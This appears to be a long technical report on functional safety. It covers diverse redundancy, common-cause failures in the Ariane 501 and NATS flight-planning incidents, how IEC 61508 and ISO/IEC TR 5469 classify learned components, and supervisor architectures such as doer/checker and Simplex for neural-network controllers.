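The score for protection against common-cause failures has a similar weakness. It is 80 points, above the required 65, but 25 of the 80 are for protection against electromagnetic interference in a future product. The prototype had no dedicated test of this protection, and without those points the score is 55. Wen and Tan present the work as a prototype and acknowledge that the comparison misses any fault that affects both channels in the same way. The thesis is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence for the percentages.

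### What the service record shows

Airbus has published some of the most useful figures. Traverse and colleagues report that by 2006 its fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours. They describe two occasions on which having two types of computer helped:

- On an A320, an air-conditioning failure overheated both computers of one type. A batch of them contained a component that did not tolerate the specified temperatures. The other type took over.
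- On an A340, an unusual failure of a single hardware component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Resetting them worked.

Both were hardware problems, so they support the use of different hardware. They say little about whether different software catches programming mistakes.

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If none of the 40 million hours had a catastrophic flight-control failure, the usual calculation for failure-free operation gives a rate below 3 / 40 million, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, with 95% confidence. This upper bound is 75 times the required limit. The figure also pools several aircraft types and software versions, and applies to the whole system, including its backups and pilots.

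Hours may be the wrong unit for measuring service experience, because a fault that only matters at touchdown has one chance to appear per flight, however long the flight lasts. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software on one Airbus A330 had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles before all three primary computers failed almost together during a landing in 2020, with no earlier sign of the problem. Such a late failure is less surprising than it sounds, because if all failure rates are treated as equally likely at the start, n flights without a failure give only an even chance that the next n will also be free of failures.

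For protective systems that rarely act, calendar time can be even more misleading. Suppose 100 plants have used the vessel's shutdown system for ten years without an accident. That is 1,000 years of service but, at one demand every five years, only 200 demands. The system could still have a fault that none of them has triggered. The record supports a PFD of at most about 1.5% with 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 1 range, although the target is SIL 3.

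An accident-free record also does not show how much of the safety came from the second channel and how much from careful development. Airbus built the A320's software to the strictest standard of the time and treated its diversity as an extra precaution, so a single good program might have had the same record.

To judge the comparator, engineers would need to know how many faults it caught and how many it missed. Manufacturers seldom publish the faults that comparators catch, partly because investigators have little to report when an aircraft switches to another computer and lands normally. If a company recorded 300 real faults, all caught, it could claim with 95% confidence that its comparator misses fewer than 1% of such faults. But because a missed fault produces no alarm, the company would have to look for misses another way, such as by replaying recorded inputs through a separate reference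 program. It would also need to separate real faults from harmless disagreements. Airbus has found it difficult to tune its monitors before an aircraft enters service, and monitors that trip too easily burden the airline.

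## Inquiries into channels that failed together

Accident investigators can recover failed equipment, rerun its software and publish the sequence of events, including some details that manufacturers keep to themselves. Two inquiries describe pairs of channels that stopped within seconds of each other. In both cases, the second channel was a standby, there to take over if the first stopped. Neither system compared the two channels' outputs, but doing so would not have helped much because both channels ran the same program.

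### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the Inquiry Board, which Lions chaired.

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. The main flight computer used data from one of them and would switch to the other if the first failed. The units had identical hardware and software, and the software was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

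Part of that software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. Its results had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let engineers restart a countdown after a late hold without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

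Times run from H0, the start of the flight sequence:

1. **Until 36 seconds**, the flight was normal. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a number that the alignment function calculated from that speed grew far beyond its usual values.
2. **At about 36.7 seconds**, the standby unit tried to convert this number to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed and the unit shut itself down.
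3. **In the next data cycle**, 72 milliseconds long, the active unit did the same. The main computer had nothing to switch to.
4. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits.
5. **At about 39 seconds**, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow. The forces tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

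The developers had found seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the margin against that trajectory.

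The software detected its own error immediately, but the specified response destroyed the rocket. After any exception, the unit had to report the failure, save the details and stop its processor. This is reasonable after a random hardware failure when a healthy standby is available, but a rocket in flight, like an aircraft, has no safe state. According to Lions, the units could have continued to send their best estimates. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from the European Space Agency, includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending best-effort data.

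Different sensors would not have saved the rocket, because both units would still have measured the same high speed. A second program from another team might have, if that team had protected the variable or stored it in a larger format. But the second team would have worked from the same specification, which required alignment during flight and a shutdown after any exception, and omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory. A second unit with different requirements offers a stronger defence. One that stopped aligning at lift-off would never have attempted the conversion.

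Testing a single unit would have been cheaper. Engineers could have put it on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory, a test that Lions says would have exposed the failure. They would not have needed a second version, because a processor shutdown can be detected without comparing outputs. The project had originally planned to include the real units in its simulations of complete flights, but Lions reports that it decided in 1992 to use software models instead.

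ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) describes the recommendations as made "without implicating the system architecture". But in the report itself, the Board calls the loss of a software function hazardous because the same software runs in both units, and says backup policies should allow for software failures.

### The flight-planning failure of August 2023

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, uses a system called FPRSA-R to convert incoming flight plans into a form that its controllers' system can read. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the primary and secondary FPRSA-R systems. The two were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on identical hardware.

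The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority appointed, explains what happened. The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had added extra waypoints to the airline's original plan. FPRSA-R had to find the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, and it accepted only waypoints that were also in the original plan. It rejected two candidates for this reason and then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

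The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The primary system could not process this result and disconnected itself to keep bad data from reaching the controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. This all happened within about 20 seconds, and recovery took most of the day.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff start to enter flight data by hand |
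| 08:59 | Engineers try restarting the software |
| 11:00 | First flight restrictions, 360 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The last of the stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | An operator isolates the faulty message on the manufacturer's instructions |
| 13:00 | Restrictions tighten to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
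| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting FPRSA-R could not help, because an upstream system kept each message until FPRSA-R had finished with it, so the same plan arrived and stopped the system again every time the connection came back. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel estimates its total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It caused no reported safety incidents. It resembled an expensive spurious trip, because air traffic control has a safe state of a kind, with fewer aircraft in the sky.

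More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. A NATS design guide described how to handle these duplicates, but the manufacturer left that logic out of the software. Both companies first believed the software had been vulnerable since it entered service in 2018. In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the problem flight plan through the original 2018 program, which sent the plan for manual handling and continued processing the rest. That program also lacked the logic for duplicates, but it had a separate check for nonsensical results, which the manufacturer dropped while rewriting the route-matching code in 2021.

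An engineer tested whether a different second channel would have helped, a question on which inquiries can usually only speculate. A secondary system running the 2018 program would not have failed on this flight plan. NATS could not simply have kept the old program as its backup, though, because the 2021 rewrite supported a new way of routing flights. A second program written by another team would also have had a good chance of handling the plan, because the guide was correct and the mistake was in the code.

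Comparing the 2018 and 2021 programs on ordinary flight plans before release would probably have missed the fault. NATS tested the 2021 version on more than 400,000 plans, and none had the combination of six attributes that triggers it. FPRSA-R processed about 15 million plans in five years, or three million a year, so the 2021 version had probably handled between five and eight million before it failed. If one plan in five to eight million triggers the fault, 400,000 realistic plans have only a 5% to 8% chance of including one. Testers would have needed plans designed to trigger each check in the old program, which would have revealed the missing check as a difference between the two programs' results.

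NATS already uses diverse software for its most critical systems, such as radio and radar, and gave cost as the main obstacle to using it more widely. The CAA panel recommended reviewing that policy, but it also wanted a simpler defence, setting aside any plan that stops the system. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, and that the error prevented it from passing the plan to staff. The panel has the better argument, because the 2018 program did set the plan aside. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have let a plan that had stopped the primary system reach the secondary.

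### Testing a set of criteria on the two cases

In their survey, Ashmore and colleagues propose eleven criteria for judging protection against software failures that affect several channels at once. One concerns the development process, five the inputs that trigger a failure, and five the wrong or missing outputs. For each criterion, they rate eight protections as offering significant benefit, moderate benefit or no benefit worth marking. They call the ratings subjective and advise against examining them too closely. Still, the two inquiries are a fair test of whether the criteria direct a designer to the right defences.

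| Case | Closest criterion | Protections with the top rating | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, input | Unlikely but sustained conditions | Extensive testing | A test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault |
| Ariane, output | Known incorrect output from all channels | Failure detection and recovery | Detection worked but led to the shutdown, and the units could not restart in flight |
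| FPRSA-R, input | Specific input pattern | Different input data for each channel | The separate feeds delivered the same plan |
| FPRSA-R, output | No output | Failure detection and recovery | Engineers received an alarm immediately, but each restart met the same plan |

Only the advice in the first row is good. Detection and recovery score well for outputs because a restart often clears a fault whose cause has passed, but in both cases the cause was still present. Ashmore and colleagues say that restarting offers little protection against sustained conditions, but their ratings for outputs don't reflect this, so a designer has to consider the input and output criteria together.

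Other ratings also fit poorly. The survey gives different software no credit against specific input patterns, although the 2018 program would have kept FPRSA-R running. For sustained conditions, the survey states both that different input data would not be expected to help and that it may help. Ariane supports the first statement. High horizontal speed was normal for the new rocket, so its trajectory was not an unlikely condition.

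Input checking is rated moderate at best, but it might have saved the rocket if the software had limited the number before converting it. NATS's first remedy for FPRSA-R was a filter on incoming messages. Nobody could have written that filter in advance, because the flight plan met the international format rules and looked valid. A check on the result would have worked, since an exit before the entry is obviously wrong, and such a rule would suit a diverse monitor.

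### What the cases leave open

Ashmore and colleagues describe three more events. In 2014 another NATS system lost its primary and secondary servers to one latent fault in their identical software, which affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. During a 2020 Airbus A330 landing, all three primary computers failed, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. In the third event, a military aircraft's computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had enough momentum to coast through, and the pilot did not notice.

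These cases show that one software fault can disable several channels at once, even after careful development and years of service. They do not show how often this happens, because investigators examine the failures and not the occasions when a second channel worked. The military case also suggests that some failures go unnoticed. Dozens of these aircraft were in service, and the fault was discovered only because a weapons test required unusually detailed recordings.

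FPRSA-R is a rare case in which the number of demands is known, but one failure in 15 million plans is still weak evidence of a rate. The usual 95% interval for a single event runs from about one in 2.7 million to one in 590 million. That range assumes that the count was planned before the failure, but here the failure prompted it. The count also includes plans handled by the 2018 program, which would not have stopped.

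A single rate of joint failure would mean little for Ariane. The overflow never shut down the inertial reference units on Ariane 4, but it shut down both on the first flight of Ariane 5. The probability of joint failure depended on the trajectory as much as on the software, so a good record in one application is weak evidence of reliability in another.

Ariane and both NATS failures also involved identical programs, so they provide no evidence of how often two different programs fail together.

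## How functional safety guidance treats learned components

Ariane's reference units failed when a new trajectory exposed their program to conditions its developers had not considered. A learned controller carries a similar risk because its behaviour depends on the conditions in its training data. The IEC wrote its software rules for programs that people write from a specification, and standards committees are still working out how far these rules can apply to trained networks.

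### Why a trained network fits the software rules badly

Suppose a company replaces the vessel's shutdown program with a small neural network that reads four sensors and decides whether to open the valve. The network multiplies the readings by stored numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*, adds up the results and passes them through two inner layers of 64 units each. Training sets all 4,545 of the network's parameters.

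Requirements tracing, which IEC 61508 calls for at SIL 3, does not work for neural networks because no particular weight implements a requirement such as "open the valve within two seconds at 2.6 bar". A rule this simple does not need a network. Companies use networks mostly for tasks that are hard to specify, such as recognising a person beside a robot in a camera image.

Reviewing a neural network's code reveals little, because the code that multiplies inputs by weights is short and the mistakes are in the weights. A reviewer can see that 26 should be 2.6, but cannot tell whether the 2,000th weight should be 1.37. Full test coverage also shows almost nothing about the network's decisions, because a single test can run every line of its code.

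The training data cause a further problem because demands are rare. With one reading a second, five years of operation produce about 158 million readings and, on average, one demand. If that demand lasts a minute, a network that never opens the valve is right on 99.99996% of readings. The technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), describes how common cases, as they accumulate in the data, can steer a model away from rare but critical ones.

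Correcting a mistake is also harder. A programmer who changes one limit can work out which other parts of the program the change affects. Retraining a network may change every weight, so engineers have to test all of its behaviour again.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and compared them with nine properties that IEC 61508-3 asks developers to achieve. Most of the research concerned correctness, completeness, freedom from built-in faults and fault tolerance. There was little work on repeatability and none on defence against common cause failure. A designer who wanted credit for using two diverse networks would have found methods in these papers for testing each network, but none for showing that the two would not fail together. The review does not cover later research.

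### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

The architecture table in Part 3 of the 2010 edition lists both diverse monitors and "artificial intelligence – fault correction". IEC neither recommends nor discourages the AI technique at SIL 1, and recommends against it at SIL 2 to 4.

The entry covers only software that uses artificial intelligence to deal with faults. A network that decides when to open the vessel's valve does something else, so it is an unlisted technique, and developers would have to persuade the assessor to accept it.

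Engineers have generally read the standard more broadly. Zhang and Li considered the 2010 edition inapplicable to neural networks because it does not recommend artificial intelligence. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) reports the same interpretation, even for networks that only perform diagnostics. Two of its four authors work for a manufacturer of industrial sensors and for the certification company TÜV Nord, so this probably reflects how the industry applies the standard. The broad reading goes beyond the entry's wording, but the rest of Part 3 leads to much the same result because an assessor would expect a specification and reviewable code.

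### Three classes of technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies each technology by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it. It is guidance, so nobody can claim compliance with it. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The vessel examples below are illustrative.

| Class | Definition | Example at the vessel |
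|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards | A linear formula that corrects the pressure reading for temperature, with coefficients that an engineer set by hand |
| II | Existing standards cover only part of it, but engineers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction | The small network with fixed weights, if engineers can prove that it always orders the valve to open above 2.6 bar |
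| III | Existing standards do not cover it, and no known methods fill the gap | A large network that judges from camera images whether the plant is about to fail |

Parts of a single component can fall into different classes. A neural network usually runs on a library of ordinary C++ code, which engineers can review as class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. A learned component may also be class I, with existing standards still applying, if training produces only a few coefficients that an engineer can check against the physics.

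The line between classes II and III depends on what engineers know how to prove. A new verification method could move an unchanged network from class III to class II. The class also depends on the application, because engineers choose case by case which properties a component must have. The same image-recognition network might be class II for counting boxes on a belt and class III for detecting people.

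### Usage levels

The second scale describes what the technology does in the system.

| Usage level | Role of the technology | Example at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to open the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network warns that a transmitter is drifting |
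| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A coding agent writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision-making | A language model suggests test cases |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network runs the feed pump in normal operation |
| D | Not part of the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A network on an isolated computer plans deliveries |

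The class and the usage level together determine what developers have to do:

- Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level.
- Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs existing standards plus a set of additional requirements suited to the level.
- For class III technology at levels A1 to C, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of methods in 2024.
- At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the separation protects the safety function.

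Levels A1 to C also allow learning only during development, and only level D allows a network to keep learning in service. ISO and IEC set a weaker condition elsewhere in the report, where they ask only for very careful consideration before anyone uses such systems at the higher levels.

The boundary between levels C and D matters for a learned controller with a conventional shutdown system behind it. With the original controls and two shutdown channels, the vessel would rupture about once in 11,000 years. If a learned controller let the pressure reach 2.6 bar once a year instead of once in five years, the vessel would rupture about once in 2,200 years, and the company would miss its target even though the shutdown system had not changed. The controller therefore affects safety indirectly and belongs at level C. If it is also class III, there is no accepted way to justify it.

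The designer could try to justify level D by making the shutdown system reliable enough to handle any controller behaviour. In the worst case, the controller's behaviour continually requires a shutdown, and the rupture rate equals the shutdown system's rate of dangerous failures. The tolerable rate of 10⁻⁴ ruptures a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the vessel's two channels have a PFH of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, about nine times too high. Using an untrusted controller with a conventional shutdown system may therefore require improving the shutdown system.

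### How a class II component earns acceptance

For class II, ISO and IEC divide the making of a learned component into three stages: collecting data, learning from them, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, find methods for achieving them and set acceptance criteria. For the vessel's network, this might go as follows:

1. **Data.** The training set should include every cause of high pressure that the HAZOP team identified, and engineers check it against the team's list.
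2. **Learning.** Small errors in a sensor reading should not change the decision. Engineers search for readings just above 2.6 bar that the network classifies as safe, and accept none.
3. **Output.** The decision has to arrive early enough for the valve to open within two seconds. Engineers measure the longest response on the real hardware.
4. **Overall argument.** They combine the results and show that the remaining risk meets a general criterion, such as being as low as reasonably practicable.

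This procedure is similar to an ordinary safety argument, but its first step relies on the HAZOP, so any cause the team missed there will be missing from both the training data and the check.

TR 5469 also lists measures for the system around the component, including testing in simulation and on real equipment, monitoring in service, and a mechanism that detects when to switch away from the network. Two of the measures involve a second channel. One is a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, and the other is redundancy, including diverse designs and ensembles (groups of models whose outputs the system combines). Two learned channels trained on the same data can share faults, just as two channels built from the same specification can. If the training data don't include a pressure surge during a power dip, both networks may fail when one occurs.

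The supervisor can be conventional software, a second safety system or a person. ISO and IEC caution that technical supervision may not be feasible where decisions are highly complex or a system has learned new behaviours. Human supervision can add its own risks. In their example, a driver who does not know about black ice cannot see why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

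### The third edition's scope

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". Under the draft of Part 1, the standard applies directly to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. The draft does not cover class III software. According to a note, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore sell a SIL 3 computer for running a class III network, but the SIL would apply only to the computer, and the network's decisions could still be wrong.

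The IEC draft of Part 3 applies the standard to class I and then lists "software technology class II and III" with no verb and no mention of TS 22440 as a condition. Read literally, the sentence would admit class III software on the same terms as class I, which would contradict Part 1. It is more likely that some words are missing, since another phrase in the same sentence is garbled and the two parts give different clause numbers for the same definitions. The draft's main clauses follow the usual software lifecycle, and none of them is about artificial intelligence.

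IEC had a chance to correct the sentence in the final draft of Part 3, which it registered in June 2026, but it had not published the new edition when voting on Part 1 closed that November. In its summary of the final Part 1, IEC calls the change a clarification of scope. It cites one specific requirement for human factors and one for security, but none for artificial intelligence, so the new material on AI seems to consist of references to other documents.

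Most of the detailed guidance will therefore have to come from TS 22440. ISO and IEC approved work on it in September 2023 and planned to publish it in 2026. Part 3 of the series, IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives application examples, and its voting and comment period closed on 10 April 2026. Until the series is complete, a developer with a class II network can identify extra methods as TR 5469 suggests, but has no agreed list of them to show an assessor.

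### Ladkin's criticism

Using a network for continuous control raises problems that do not arise when a network answers separate questions. Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 describes only networks that answer separate questions. He quotes a passage in which an "algorithm" queries a "model" that holds knowledge, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software, which engineers can often handle under IEC 61508.

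Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. From the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the control commands so that the pilot could fly normally even after losing some control surfaces. Because the network was part of the controller, a wrong output could directly cause an accident. Ladkin concludes that the architecture in TR 5469 does not fit such systems, so publishing the report will not settle how to make them safe.

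The published text differs from the wording he quotes. It describes a model as computing its output from parameters and inputs, with safety depending on both the model and its parameters. A fixed network that controls an aircraft fits this description, so part of the objection no longer applies. Another part still does, since ISO and IEC acknowledge in a note that their diagram of the three stages omits the feedback loops of systems that change the situation they respond to.

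Because of those loops, a new learned controller could pass every test on recordings from the old controller and still fail in service. If the new controller lets the vessel's pressure rise slightly too far, its next reading is higher, and it must make its next decision in a state that the old controller might never have reached and that the recordings would therefore not include. Networks that keep learning, as NASA's did, are even harder to assess, because the network in use is no longer the one that engineers tested.

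### Answers without a specification to check them against

Ladkin suggests treating some learned components as *oracular subsystems*, which answer questions about a subject area. He defines three properties for judging them:

- A component is *precise* if its questions have definite answers in the real world, and *vague* otherwise. Whether the pressure exceeds 2.6 bar is precise. Whether a medical scan looks normal is vague.
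- It is *accurate* if its answers agree with the real ones.
- It is *traceable* if it can give a chain of reasoning that justifies an answer.

Deep neural networks are vague in this sense, but they may still be accurate. No specification defines a "normal" scan, so engineers have to judge the accuracy of a network that reads scans from experience, expert opinion and what later happens to the patients.

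This limits what testing can establish. Suppose a network must be wrong on no more than 1 scan in 2,000, and engineers test it on 6,000 scans labelled by experts. If the network just meets the requirement, it will make about three mistakes. If the experts mislabel 1 scan in 100, the network will also disagree with the labels on about 60 scans where it is right. Engineers would have to investigate all 63 or so disagreements to find the three real mistakes, without a specification that defines the right answer. Comparing the network with a second one would not establish the right answer either.

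Ladkin's approach does reduce the task in one respect. If a system uses a component to answer only certain questions, engineers need to show only that it answers those questions accurately. A continuous controller would have to be accurate on every input within its operating range, which is far more demanding. Ladkin leaves open how to turn accuracy into a figure for risk, although functional safety standards depend on such figures.

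He also mentions that engineers would want training on the same data to produce the same decisions, whatever order the network receives the data in. Researchers have found publicly available networks that lack this property. A company that retrains such a network, even on the same data, cannot assume that its earlier test results still apply.

### The case for admitting learned components under supervision

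The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, takes a more permissive view. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), an IET working group that included former safety inspectors accepts that learned components cannot meet conventional good practice. The group proposes filling the gap with "alternative safety arguments" under ten headings, including data, security and human factors.

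The argument for using such components is based on the balance of risks. If a guard keeps people away from a machine, an occasional wrong decision does little harm and the benefits may outweigh it. The benefits can also outweigh the harm if a network detects threats that earlier systems could not, or replaces error-prone human judgement. IET does not extend this reasoning to high-consequence applications, where engineers already know how to achieve a tolerable risk by conventional means. The vessel belongs in that group, since a simple comparison with 2.6 bar is enough.

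The IET expects many systems to need a "safety jacket", a fixed set of rules around the network to stop it from acting outside safe limits. It also recognises that the network may increase the number of demands on the safety system, as in the example of the learned controller at level C.

Supervision answers much of Ladkin's concern when engineers can state the hazard precisely, even if they cannot specify the task. They may be unable to define the best way to run the vessel's pump, for example, but still agree that the pressure must stay below a certain value. A conventional shutdown system can enforce that limit without any information about the network. Supervision helps much less when the hazard is vague. If a robot must stop whenever a person is in danger, and only a network can recognise the person, a rule-based supervisor has nothing reliable to check. Engineers then have to replace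 the vague condition with a precise one, such as something breaking a light beam, and accept more unnecessary stops.

Klüver and colleagues report that, in current practice, a conventional monitor takes over the safety requirements of the learned component it watches, so the monitor has to achieve the whole SIL alone. The designer cannot claim extra credit under the N+1 rule either, because the network has no systematic capability to contribute. Klüver and colleagues suggest that learned algorithms could still reduce dangerous failures by adding diversity. A network that can trigger a shutdown but never prevent one would give the vessel some extra protection, but it would also cause more spurious trips, and the designer could not count the protection towards the SIL.

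The supervisor also has to stay switched on. In 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car's software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted a separate automatic braking system, but Uber had disabled it and relied on its own, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact.

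## Arrangements for checking a learned controller

Designers who keep a supervisor switched on also have to decide what it checks, what happens when a check fails, and which parts must meet the SIL.

Take a water tank that must never fill above 10 m. A neural network sets the inflow once a second to keep enough water for the plant downstream, and a separate valve can shut the inflow off. Designers could guard against the network's mistakes in four ways:

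1. Two separately trained networks calculate the inflow, and the pump runs only while they agree.
2. One network sets the inflow, and a conventional checker can stop it.
3. One network sets the inflow until a monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller. Engineers call this the *Simplex* arrangement.
4. One network proposes each inflow, and two independently built checkers must both permit it.

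### What the pattern catalogue allows

Engineers call a component that does the work a *doer* and one that only judges the result a *checker*. *Safety Architecture & Redundancy Patterns* (Koopman, 2025), a university lecture, covers such pairs and the use of redundancy to detect faults and to continue operating after a fault. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) uses Koopman's names in a design tool that picks a pattern for each software function and assigns its parts to processor cores. For each pattern, the tool's catalogue lists the SILs it suits, the faults it covers and how many levels below the function's SIL the doer may be.

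| Arrangement | Closest pattern | SIL of the function | Doer may be lower by | Faults covered | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks that must agree | 2-of-2 | 3 to 4 | 0 levels | hardware and systematic | silent |
| One checker, lower SILs | low-SIL diverse doer/checker | 1 to 2 | 1 level | hardware and systematic | active |
| One checker, SIL 3 | high-SIL isolated doer/checker | 3 | 0 levels | hardware | silent |
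| Simplex | no direct equivalent | | | | |
| Two checkers | mixed-SIL doer/checker | 3 to 4 | 2 levels | hardware and systematic | silent |

"Silent" means that the function stops giving outputs. "Active" means that it may go on giving them, even wrong ones.

At SIL 3 and above, only the pattern with two checkers allows the doer to have a lower SIL than the function. Even a doer two levels below SIL 3 must meet SIL 1, and a trained network has no recognised systematic capability, so the checkers still have to meet the function's full SIL.

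Aviation splits assurance requirements in a similar way, using levels from A (the strictest) to E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical split in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complex function it checks meets level C. The paper also notes that engineers have no agreed way to demonstrate assurance for a learned component, so even level C is hard to claim.

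Developing the doer to a lower SIL saves money because development costs rise steeply with the level. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki assume by default that SIL 3 software costs 5.18 times the baseline and SIL 1 software 1.13 times. When they let the doer be one level lower, 48 of 54 optimal designs became cheaper, by up to 19.6%. Their cost figures are illustrative, but a saving is plausible.

Meeting the SIL ranges in the catalogue is necessary but does not prove that a design is good enough. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki do not calculate failure rates or consider common causes of failure that affect separate parts of the hardware. In their tool, "diverse" means different types of processor core, so one network copied onto two types of core would pass, although both copies make the same mistakes. They acknowledge that addressing design faults that recur in every implementation requires diverse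 software development, which the tool cannot establish.

### Two learned channels that must agree

If two networks must agree before the pump may run, either can stop it, so the arrangement is 1oo2 in IEC 61508's notation. No other safeguard prevents an overflow, so the networks themselves must meet the SIL. The catalogue allows no reduction for either channel, and the N+1 rule adds a level only to elements that already have one. A comparator developed to SIL 3 does not change this, because it checks only whether the outputs match.

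The comparator stops the pump when the two networks disagree. They will rarely calculate exactly the same inflow, so the comparator needs a tolerance that allows for small differences, such as commands of 0.031 and 0.034 m³/s. Setting it involves the same compromise as in testing before release. Larger differences can be harmless too. One network may fill the tank early, before a period of high demand, while the other waits. Both plans are safe, but the comparator would stop the pump.

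The arrangement catches corrupted memory, a frozen processor and errors specific to one training run. It misses errors that the networks share, including those caused by gaps in shared training data. If no training recording shows the level above 9.5 m, both networks may command full inflow at 9.9 m. Changing the size or structure of one network would not supply the missing recordings.

### One conventional checker

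A conventional checker can use a rule that engineers wrote and reviewed. According to lecture slides from Brown University, the checker must have a higher SIL than the doer, and engineers must be confident that neither detection nor the emergency action will fail. The SIL therefore depends on the checker, its sensors and the valve.

Fenn and colleagues warn that a simple range check may not be enough for a learned doer. An inflow of 0.04 m³/s is within the pump's range and harmless when the tank is half full, but dangerous when the level is 9.95 m, so the monitor has to consider the level as well as the command. If the network performs badly in part of its operating range, the monitor also has to reject its outputs there. Each such rule makes the monitor harder to verify. In the extreme case, the monitor recalculates much of what the controller does and loses the simplicity that justified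 it, which Risknowlogy lists as a common mistake.

The checker must also be able to stop the pump. In Risknowlogy's design, the checker opens a gate for one cycle after each successful check, so the gate stays closed if the checker crashes.

A refusal need not stop the plant at once. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe a language model that plans how a process plant should recover from a fault, with conventional controllers still running the equipment:

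1. The model receives the plant's state, the fault and relevant entries from a database of the plant's equipment and limits.
2. It proposes an action, such as a new temperature setting.
3. An external checker accepts or rejects the proposal.
4. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. If no attempt succeeds, conventional safety logic takes over.

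Vyas and colleagues compare two kinds of checker. One applies rules, such as whether the named valve exists and whether the plant can move directly to the proposed state. It is fast, but it would accept a temperature that the cooling system, already at full power, cannot reach. The other runs the proposal on a simulation of the plant, which can expose that problem but takes longer and so allows fewer attempts. The model and the checker use the same database. If the database overstates the cooling capacity, the model may propose an impossible setting and the checker may accept it.

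With a single checker, nothing exposes a mistake in the checker itself, such as a limit of 100 m instead of 10 m.

### The Simplex arrangement

Where stopping the equipment is dangerous or expensive, a backup has to take over when the monitor rejects the learned controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, say the Simplex arrangement began as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. In this arrangement, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the equipment. A monitor tracks the equipment's state and switches to a simpler controller when necessary.

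The SIL depends on the monitor, the simple controller, the switch between controllers, and the sensors and actuators they use. This reverses the usual division in aviation, where the main function can be at level A and its backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest that a learned main function could have level C and its backup level A. But in the ordinary backup pattern, the main function must detect its own failure, which is difficult for a neural network. Simplex gives that task to a separate monitor.

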